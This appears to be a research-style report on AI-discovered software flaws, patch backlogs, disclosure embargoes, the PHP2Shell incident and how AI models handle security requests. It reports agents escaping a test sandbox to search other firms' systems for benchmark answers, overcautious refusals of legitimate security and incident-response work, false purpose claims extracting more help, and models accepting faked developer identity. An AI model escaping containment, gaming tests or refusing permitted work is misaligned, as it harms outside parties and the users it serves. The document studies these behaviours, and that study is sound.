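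The count also misses some repairs. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch by scanning the code with Claude. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that projects patched before Anthropic reported them, and Garrity found 18 of these.

These gaps probably explain less than the shortage of labour does. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had very little spare time, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly so they could design patches. It also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only finished repairs, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. In October, Anthropic (2026) still judged that the project had not reduced risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever.

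Companies that repair their own code appear to be much faster. Claude Security customers patched about 700 flaws a week in the product's first three weeks, around 30 times the weekly rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic does not say how many flaws they left unpatched. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in one version of Firefox is more informative, because Firefox is open source and so private code cannot explain the difference. Mozilla has paid engineers who can change the program and release it without waiting for a volunteer.

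### Can outsiders check the figures?

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

The complaint about details was fair at the time. Anthropic had opened a public ledger of its findings on 22 May. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger contained only 27 fixed flaws and that nothing had been added in nearly three weeks. The dashboard showed a count of 88 published advisories, the notices that tell users about a flaw.

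The ledger relies on hash commitments. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding while the flaw is still secret and the full document once the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was real or serious. It doesn't fully prove the commitment date either, since that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance on the ledger.

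Anthropic added many more details in late August. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, still could not reconcile the figures, because the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard showed 421. By November the dashboard listed public advisories for flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database, among others. Readers can check those against the projects' own records, so Schneier's objection now applies mainly to the tens of thousands of candidates that remain secret.

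Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. On the November dashboard, the outside firms agreed on 96% of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, up from 62.4% of those reviewed by May. But the newer comparison covers only findings on the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so findings that a firm had downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

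### From worthless reports to too many good ones

In 2025, strangers sent maintainers long, confident AI-generated reports of flaws that did not exist. The podcast episode *Curl vs AI* (Open Source Security, 2025) compared the effect on curl to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a server by flooding it with useless requests. curl closed its bug bounty completely on 1 February 2026 (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

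AI tools were already improving by then. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a conference talk that winter in which Stenberg complained about the bad reports but also said that AI sometimes found flaws other tools had missed. In March curl went back to HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports, and the new reports were better and more numerous. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post, says that about 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities and mentions an informal poll showing the same trend at dozens of other projects. By Stenberg's later count, another 43% or so of the year's reports described ordinary bugs. Together, the figures suggest that nearly six reports in ten pointed to a real defect.

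Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Eighteen reports arrived within 24 hours that month, as many as in two months of 2024. By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

Good reports can take up far more of a maintainer's time than bad ones. A maintainer can close a worthless report after spotting the mistake, but a valid one needs a severity rating, a repair, a test, an advisory and a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad report takes one hour and a good one takes eight. Ten reports, one of them good, would take 17 hours. Twenty reports, 12 of them good, would take 104 hours, about six times as long. Users would get 12 repairs instead of one, but the maintainers would have to find another 87 hours.

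Maintainers can't simply ignore the less important reports. If curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can list it. Stenberg also says AI-generated reports run to hundreds of lines, and that many describe combinations of settings nobody is likely to use.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working longer hours than ever and that his spouse had raised concerns about it for the first time. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg called the break possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Attackers can read those reports too, a drawback Stenberg accepts.

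Ignoring AI findings altogether would have been dangerous. On 15 September an Anthropic employee used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although Stenberg thinks a successful attack was unlikely.

### Can AI models write the patches?

If repairs are the bottleneck, AI models could help by writing them. In the test at 1Password, whose method Trail of Bits disputed, 26% of complex repairs succeeded. The best system on PatchBench solved 59% of the benchmark's tasks.

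*Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026) helps explain the failures by examining 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Only 13.2% failed to compile, but 51.4% took a fundamentally wrong approach. The patches averaged 0.832 for keeping the program working and only 0.251 for removing the flaw. A maintainer who checked only that the program still worked would accept many bad patches. Partial successes were rare, so maintainers can seldom build on a failed patch to finish the repair. The models repaired 45% of infinite loops but none of the input-checking flaws.

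Other systems have scored higher. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, reports that SAN2PATCH reached 79.5% in its developers' own tests. SAN2PATCH explores several lines of reasoning before choosing a repair. The review concludes that feedback and multi-step reasoning improve repairs, but notes that most tests cover only a few programming languages or collections of known flaws. The score is not directly comparable with those in *Why LLMs Fail*, because the flaws and the definitions of success differ.

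Weak tests can also inflate success rates. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people who patch software with AI help, cites an analysis of SWE-bench, a widely used test of general programming. The analysis found that 31% of the passing patches relied on weak test cases.

Whether an unreliable model saves time depends on how long its patches take to review. Let v be the time to review an AI-written patch, h the time to write one by hand, and p the chance that the model's patch is correct. If the maintainer reviews the model's patch first and writes a new one whenever it is wrong, the average time is:

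v + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h only if p is greater than v/h. If a review takes two hours and a repair by hand takes four, the model has to be right more than half the time. At PatchBench's 59%, the average time per repair falls from 4 hours to about 3.6. At 79.5% it falls to 2.8, and at 26% it rises to about 5. The formula optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every bad patch.

AI-generated patches have had mixed results at real projects. Some of the patches OSS Scanner proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. According to Zemlin's *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but later called some AI-generated patches "pretty good".

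### Money, better reports and deadlines

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations in April, with $2.5 million going to two security initiatives through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. At the illustrative wage of $100 an hour used by Aniszczyk and colleagues, this would buy 40,000 hours of work, or about nine hours for each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws. The money might be enough to clear the backlog if all of it paid for repairs, but the organisations have other work to fund, and Anthropic is only one of many sources of reports.

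The larger sums come as credits rather than cash. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. Credits pay for scans and draft patches, but volunteers cannot use them to replace lost wages. Companies that rely on open-source software have not made up the difference. While curl refused vulnerability reports in July, it kept serving customers with paid support contracts, but no new companies signed up.

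Finders can reduce maintainers' work by sending better reports. Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, a program that reproduces the flaw, and a patch, and says that even a patch that gets 80% of the way is valuable. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a candidate patch when it has one and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. Maintainers fixed 56% of flaws in the Microsoft and GitHub pilot, where reports came with suggested repairs, compared with 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, though the pilot projects already had other support.

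From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 90-day disclosure window will shrink to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic reasons that other people with AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months, and that AI can speed up repairs. The new limits don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress.

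Thirty days is tight even for an experienced team. curl's maintainers confirmed September's serious flaw within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks, but the fix still came out 29 days after the report.

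## Does a published fix help attackers before users install it?

Yes, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any machine whose owner has not yet installed the update. AI tools have made this faster, and in the quickest reported cases attack attempts began within minutes or hours of the first public hint. Keeping a fix secret until release still helps, but for less time than it used to, because other people may find the same flaw with similar tools. In October 2026, details of two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, leaked before the fix was out, which put a large share of the world's websites at risk. Attack attempts soon followed, though by the end of the month there were no reports of mass break-ins.

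### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the first public sign of a fix and its installation by users. In open-source projects, it often opens before users have anything to install, because developers add the fix to the public code and discuss it days or weeks before publishing an official release. Obenour (2026) complained in May on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that users could no longer wait for the release and had to review individual code changes instead. Few organisations have the staff to do that.

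If the owner removes a flaw before the first release, there is no patch gap. But the PHP2Shell flaws were more than a decade old and affected every version from PHP 5.4.0 onwards, so fixing them left a gap on every server that had not updated.

Attackers learned from patches long before language models existed. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do some of this work. Their system took the old and new versions of a program and produced inputs that triggered the repaired flaw. It succeeded for five Microsoft programs. The researchers warned that because Windows Update delivered patches to users at different times, the first to receive a patch could attack those still waiting for it.

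Their method did not work on every patch, and attackers usually still needed an expert to read code for hours. Some maintainers tried to slow the expert down by mixing security fixes with unrelated changes. In the July piece for PentesterLab, Nyffenegger doubts that this still works, because a language model can search thousands of changed lines almost as easily as twenty.

### How quickly do attacks follow a public notice?

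In 2024, Fang and colleagues measured how much a public description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. They tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it. The sample is small and the model is old. Current models can find many flaws without a description, so publishing one may now affect where attackers look first more than whether they succeed.

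*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites that experiment along with reports of fast attacks on real software. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, nine hours after its advisory appeared, although nobody had published a proof of concept. The first attempt on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came 20 hours after its advisory. Security firms tend to publicise the fastest cases, so these times are a poor guide to the typical flaw.

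People can sometimes build an exploit from just a hint about a flaw. In July 2026, researchers said publicly that they had found a flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, and other people built working exploits before the full details came out. According to PentesterLab, much the same happened that month with a flaw in WordPress, the website software.

Madhavapeddy also cites Google's *M-Trends 2026*, which puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. The mean was about 63 days in 2018–19 and fell below zero in 2024. This is weaker evidence about the patch gap than it seems, because an attacker who strikes before a patch exists did not learn about the flaw from the patch, and the average covers only flaws that someone attacked. The drop shows that attackers have become faster, or better at finding flaws first, but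 it doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Are embargoes still worth keeping?

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that embargoes no longer give open-source projects enough time.

A flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, was reported privately on 11 August 2026, the fix became public on 14 August, and the release followed on 20 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Madhavapeddy had published the fix early so that more people could review it. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack, six days before cohttp users had a release to install.

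Madhavapeddy also tested how little an attacker would need to know. An agent that knew only roughly what kind of flaw to look for found several related flaws, and building an exploit that worked on a test server took under a minute. Madhavapeddy concludes that a question on a mailing list or an odd code change can be enough of a hint for someone else's agent to start searching. Open projects can hardly avoid giving such hints because they do most of their work in public.

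The ten-minute figure comes from one website. Automated scanners constantly try this well-known kind of attack, so the timing of the requests may have been a coincidence. Counting similar requests from the days before the repair would help rule that out. The agent test has a similar weakness, because a false rumour might also lead an agent to a real flaw, in which case the agent's skill would matter more than the hint.

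Contributors to oss-security had argued about embargoes that spring. Willy Tarreau (2026), lead developer of the web traffic distributor HAProxy, wrote that embargoes now make users less secure, because anyone else who finds the flaw can attack them while the developers wait. Tarreau releases each fix at once and leaves unneeded details out of its description. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, advised projects to refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI, since they cannot know who else has run the same tool.

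Bachmeyer's and Madhavapeddy's reasons call for different remedies. Projects can work more secretly if hints are the problem, but if other people are finding the flaw on their own, more secrecy won't help and the project has to repair it faster.

*LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, from the Linux news site LWN, says maintainers are seeing several people find the same flaw during an embargo. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes how a public code change in May broke the embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. A researcher noticed the fix and published an account of the flaw under another name.

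Other contributors defended private handling. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, accepted that developers could work on a fix in public without revealing sensitive details, but called public vulnerability reports careless because they give attackers a roadmap. Holt (2026), of the MidnightBSD operating system, pointed out that volunteers have day jobs and cannot patch a flaw that someone publishes during the workday.

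Holt's objection applies to flaws published without a fix. Tarreau's practice avoids it only if a developer has time to write the fix quickly, and many don't. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

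### PHP2Shell

In 2024, a PHP developer fixing another problem noticed that PHP might corrupt its own memory if a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment. The security team suspected that someone could exploit this but found no way to. Every fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking other developers' extensions, and they could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes the delay in fixing it to slow decision-making and a lack of staff.

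On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August it reported an attack that let a stranger run code on a web server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The PHP Foundation made the repair its security staff's top priority from then on. A third company, Wiz, found the flaw on 19 August with the help of models from Google and OpenAI. Within two days Wiz had a working attack on WordPress, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026).

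The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned release. That afternoon, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. A forum user who didn't know about the restrictions had accidentally broken the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reported that the team announced the time but not the affected versions, and reserved the right to publish sooner.

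Two companies helping with the repair then revealed more information. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, released versions containing the fix. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of exploitation had justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports.

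The official fixes came out on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

Accounts differ on when the attacks began. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first attempt reached a small network of decoy servers about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the fix. Over 48 hours, attempts came from only nine addresses, and none could have succeeded because the decoys were not running vulnerable software. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says mass activity began soon after the patches. If the earlier date is right, the leak on 20 October cannot have caused the first attempts.

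By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass exploitation. Four days later, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". In December, Irei asked whether the alarm had been an overreaction. Some intruders may have gone unnoticed, since anyone who wants to keep access to a server has a reason to hide, but thousands of vandalised or locked websites would have been hard to miss.

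Someone published another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and users waited about four weeks for a fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November, PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the original PHP2Shell repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Did the audits make PHP users safer?

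The audits ended a two-year delay in fixing a PHP weakness. The PHP team had known about it since 2024 but prioritized the fix only after someone built a working attack.

They probably also came in time. Three teams found the flaw within three weeks, so an attacker with similar tools might well have found it too. The three searches were not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and Wiz used an OpenAI model. But attackers can also use popular models if they get past the safety filters.

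However, earlier AI audits had missed the flaw. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* says that every lab had already examined PHP extensively with AI. Calif's researchers found the flaw only after they based their questions to the AI tools on a similar PHP flaw that Stefan Esser had discovered in 2004.

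The benefit also depended on whether users could update. PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for versions older than 8.2. Greig cites an estimate from Cisco Talos, a security research group, that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. For those systems, the audits helped only if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Otherwise, their owners face a publicly documented attack that they can stop only by upgrading or taking other precautions.

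### Ways to narrow the gap

A project can prepare the fix in a private branch, a copy of the code that outsiders cannot see, and publish it only with the release. For cohttp, this would have removed the six days in which attackers could read the fix but most users could not install it. However, fewer people review a fix prepared this way. Large projects also have to share it with distributors in advance, and any of them can release it early, as Chainguard did.

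Handling vulnerabilities privately also takes staff time. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes were "bursting at the seams". In June, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which offers projects a shared disclosure process and a maintainer of last resort. OpenUK notes that Akrites' confidentiality and funding by technology companies are in some tension with the open-source practice of working in public.

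Automatic updates shorten the part of the gap that users control. Google can send fixes directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy notes that OCaml's developers have no control over the machines that run their software. Hosting companies can do some of this updating. Before the PHP release, the company behind Laravel, a popular toolkit for PHP websites, worked with the PHP Foundation to get patched versions onto its hosting services quickly. However, owners often send updates to a few users first in case something breaks, and this creates the staggered delivery that Brumley and colleagues warned about.

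Some contributors to oss-security wondered whether projects would stop making releases and tell everyone to run the latest development code. Willy Tarreau (2026) replied that this would cause more problems than it solved. Separate stable versions let developers try risky changes without endangering users. Without those versions, necessary improvements would become harder to make.

Projects can also publish the fix first and the details later. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has normally waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing technical details. The delay helps less if an AI model can work out the details from the patch, but it still stops the least skilled attackers from copying a finished explanation.

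PHP's advance notice gave website owners nearly a day to prepare and revealed very little to attackers, because PHP is a huge program. A notice about a small library would reveal much more. Nyffenegger suggests going further and presenting security fixes as routine cleanup, but users who don't know that an update is urgent may put it off.

### Is 90 days too long?

Many people who find flaws give the owner up to 90 days before publishing them, a limit that Project Zero popularised after 2014. The risk of waiting depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw in the meantime. The first row of the table uses RAND's 2017 estimate of 6% a year. Nobody has measured the current rate, so the other two rows use invented rates.

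| Chance that someone else finds the flaw | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% a day | 0.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 1% a day | 6.8% | 26% | 60% |

At the old rate of rediscovery, an owner could take the full 90 days at little risk. If the rate were 1% a day, someone else would find more than half of all flaws within that time. Some of those finders would report the flaw instead of exploiting it, but the case for a shorter limit would still be strong.

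PHP2Shell shows how a short limit can expose websites to attack before a fix is available. The repair took 71 days from the first report, within the 90-day limit. Anthropic's coming 30-day limit for serious flaws would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. Even with the possible 14-day extension, attackers would have had the details for almost four weeks before website owners could install a fix. However, a firm deadline might have made the PHP team decide faster, since the problem had gone unrepaired for two years without one.

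Ninety days is a reasonable upper limit for difficult repairs, but too long as a normal wait for flaws found with AI. cohttp released its fix nine days after the report, and curl took 29 days to fix its serious flaw. Owners should also be ready to publish early if the details leak, attacks begin or a second person reports the same flaw, which happened on the first day for PHP2Shell.

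## Can an AI model tell a project owner from an attacker?

A model usually can't tell a project owner from an attacker by the request alone, because both can submit the same public code and ask for the same proof. A model that sees only the text has to help both or refuse both. In a November 2026 test of ten models, five of the seven closed models, which run only through their developers' services, refused every risky request but also 28–62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models helped with nearly everything. In July, closed models had also refused much of the work involved in the AI company Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as control of a website, is more useful, but it proves little for open-source code, which anyone can copy.

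### Why the wording proves little

Anyone can download an open-source image library, give it to an AI model and ask for a file that crashes it. The library's maintainer might do this to confirm a bug, while an attacker might do it to start developing an exploit. Either can easily claim that the work is authorised.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably work out a user's intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three refused one and complied with the other.

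Linder and colleagues propose ignoring a request's stated purpose and rating it by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, how much expertise the task takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Under this scheme, a request to scan private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, but it contributes much more if it also asks for an exploit.

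This would make refusals more consistent, but an owner and a thief who send the same request would still get the same answer. The framework helps a developer decide which requests are worth granting to everyone.

### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Developers can build refusal into the model itself. They write a policy, collect examples of requests that break it, and train the model to decline similar ones.

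AI developers can also put a filter around the model. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to check for particular kinds of misuse during a conversation. A filter can stop the conversation or pass it to a weaker model.

Monitoring an account's activity over a longer period can catch an attacker who splits an attack into many small requests, each of which looks harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where minor requests added up to a serious attack. But monitoring has a drawback for honest users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the filters for approved security workers, generally requires them to let the company retain their data, and an owner with secret source code may not want to agree.

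Filters produce almost all refusals by current closed models. In the November test, 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%) came from filters and 28 came from the models themselves. This helps project owners because the model's developer can loosen a filter for one customer without training a new model.

Developers also choose how cautious a filter should be. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model had a "safety margin", meaning that Anthropic had chosen to block some harmless requests to make sure of catching dangerous ones. The company sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It puts exploit development in the second most dangerous category because both professionals and criminals do it every day. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The filter could not establish either, so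 Anthropic planned to block exploit development until it could better limit access to trustworthy users.

People keep finding jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards, so refusals delay some attackers but don't reliably stop them all.

### How did ten models behave?

CyberDualEval, the November test, measures how well models separate safe security requests from risky ones. Saebo and colleagues took 430 known flaws, mostly from public collections of real vulnerabilities, and made three requests about each. The first gives the model the code and asks it to find and explain a flaw. The second describes the flaw and asks for a proof of concept, and the third asks for a full exploit. Each model tried each of the 1,290 requests once.

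The benchmark counts every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proofs of concept can be safe or risky, so three security experts rated how much more work it would take to turn a minimal proof of concept into a real attack.

| Level | What a minimal proof provides | Who could finish the attack | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
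| 2 | A limited foothold | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that needs adapting to the target | An experienced attack specialist | 80 |
| 4 | The attack itself, perhaps with a trivial change | A competent engineer or even a beginner | 193 |

Nearly half of the flaws are at level 4. For some kinds of flaw, a proof of concept hardly differs from an exploit. If a website wrongly runs commands that a visitor types in, the simplest proof is to run a harmless command, which an attacker only has to replace with a harmful one.

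In the main results, levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 703 risky requests. They also refused all 157 requests for the safer proofs of concept, so their refusals evidently did not depend on how dangerous each proof was.

They differed mainly in how they treated requests for analysis. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6% of all safe requests, so it refused roughly half of the requests for analysis. Anthropic's help page says that all users can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code with its generally available models, but the filter seems to have blocked much of this work. The practical effect may be smaller, because the benchmark counts it as a refusal when Anthropic's service switches to the older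 Opus 5, and a real user might still get an answer from that model.

Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting one. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0. GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.724. A rule that considers only the type of output requested, answering every request for analysis and refusing everything else, would have scored 0.733, higher than any model.

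The other two closed models helped with some risky requests, but they were poor at telling risky proofs from safer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the safer proofs more often than the riskier ones (93.0% versus 75.8%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safer proofs and 13% of the riskier ones.

Filters can also act too late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, or small pieces of text, before a refusal. In 12 cases, a filter or refusal stopped Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra after the model had left a working proof or exploit in its workspace.

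The test also included three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. Saebo and colleagues could check the answers automatically for 401 requests. On these, the open-weight models succeeded on 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones, so an owner and an attacker would get about equally good help. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it answered, so owners who switch to an open-weight model to avoid refusals may get weaker analysis.

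### Is the benchmark's line in the right place?

Some of the evidence supports putting the line between levels 2 and 3. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek and MiMo, to build exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, a proof of concept raised DeepSeek's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 flaws. At level 3, it raised MiMo's from 11 to 18 of 24. Proofs of concept at the lower levels helped much less.

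The experts did not always agree on a flaw's level, however. Any two of them gave the same level in 52.5% of comparisons and put the flaw on the same side of the line in 82.4%. Three experts rated each flaw, so on about a quarter of the flaws they split two to one over whether a proof would be safe. A model is unlikely to match the experts' line on those requests except by luck. This disagreement does not justify refusing every proof of concept, because many of the level 1 cases are simple crashes.

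Moving the line also changes how overcautious a model looks. The table recalculates GPT-6 Astra's result for each possible position.

| Proofs of concept counted as safe | Safe requests in total | Share that GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 529 | 20% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 587 | 28% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 667 | 36% |
| All levels | 860 | 51% |

The rule that analysis is always safe is doubtful too. DeepSeek built working exploits for 29 of the 51 flaws at levels 3 and 4 from the code and a description of the flaw, without a proof of concept. An attacker could therefore get a description from a strong closed model and have an open-weight model write the attack. Anthropic gives a similar reason for trying to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If other models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, so that people can fix it.

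The rule that harms project owners most is that a model should refuse every request for an exploit. A working exploit is the strongest confirmation that a flaw is dangerous. Most repairs don't need one, but the PHP2Shell repair became a priority only after someone had built an attack. If a model had helped PHP's developers build that attack in 2024, CyberDualEval would have counted the help as a failure. The rule makes sense for an anonymous user, since the model has no evidence of their authority, but less sense for an owner who can show that the code is theirs.

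### Does it help to say who you are?

Stating a legitimate purpose has unpredictable effects. Saebo and colleagues added short introductions to 50 of the tasks, in which the user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's security team, a hired tester or a researcher measuring AI models. Three of the five models they tried hardly changed. The share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the introduction. The share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra refused fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, so an attacker could get more help from it by lying about their purpose.

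Earlier research also found that such claims can make models more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. The requests that mentioned authorisation may have been more sensitive, so the researchers removed the claims and kept the tasks. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves caused many of the refusals.

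Campbell and colleagues suspect that models learn to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. The comparison is based on only about 30 refusals of requests that included such a claim, and the models tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

A model could try to test the user's knowledge instead. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that would verify it. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could not prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted the user as a developer after reading answers prepared from public information.

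The mistake did not unlock anything. Qwen and Mistral said that the user had gained no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. The mistake could matter more in a system where the model's judgment of who the user is decides which tools they may run. The same kind of test would be useless for an open-source project, because anyone can read the code and answer detailed questions about it. Abbas and Xu conclude that a separate security system must verify identity, and that nothing in the conversation should be able to change its result.

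### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers. Of the tasks they discussed with each other during the incident, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not improve their test scores.

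Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. Its staff had a record of more than 17,000 actions and needed to find out which systems and passwords the intruder had reached.

Hugging Face first gave the incident record to leading commercial models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had refused much of the work.

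The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the stolen passwords in the record also stayed within the company.

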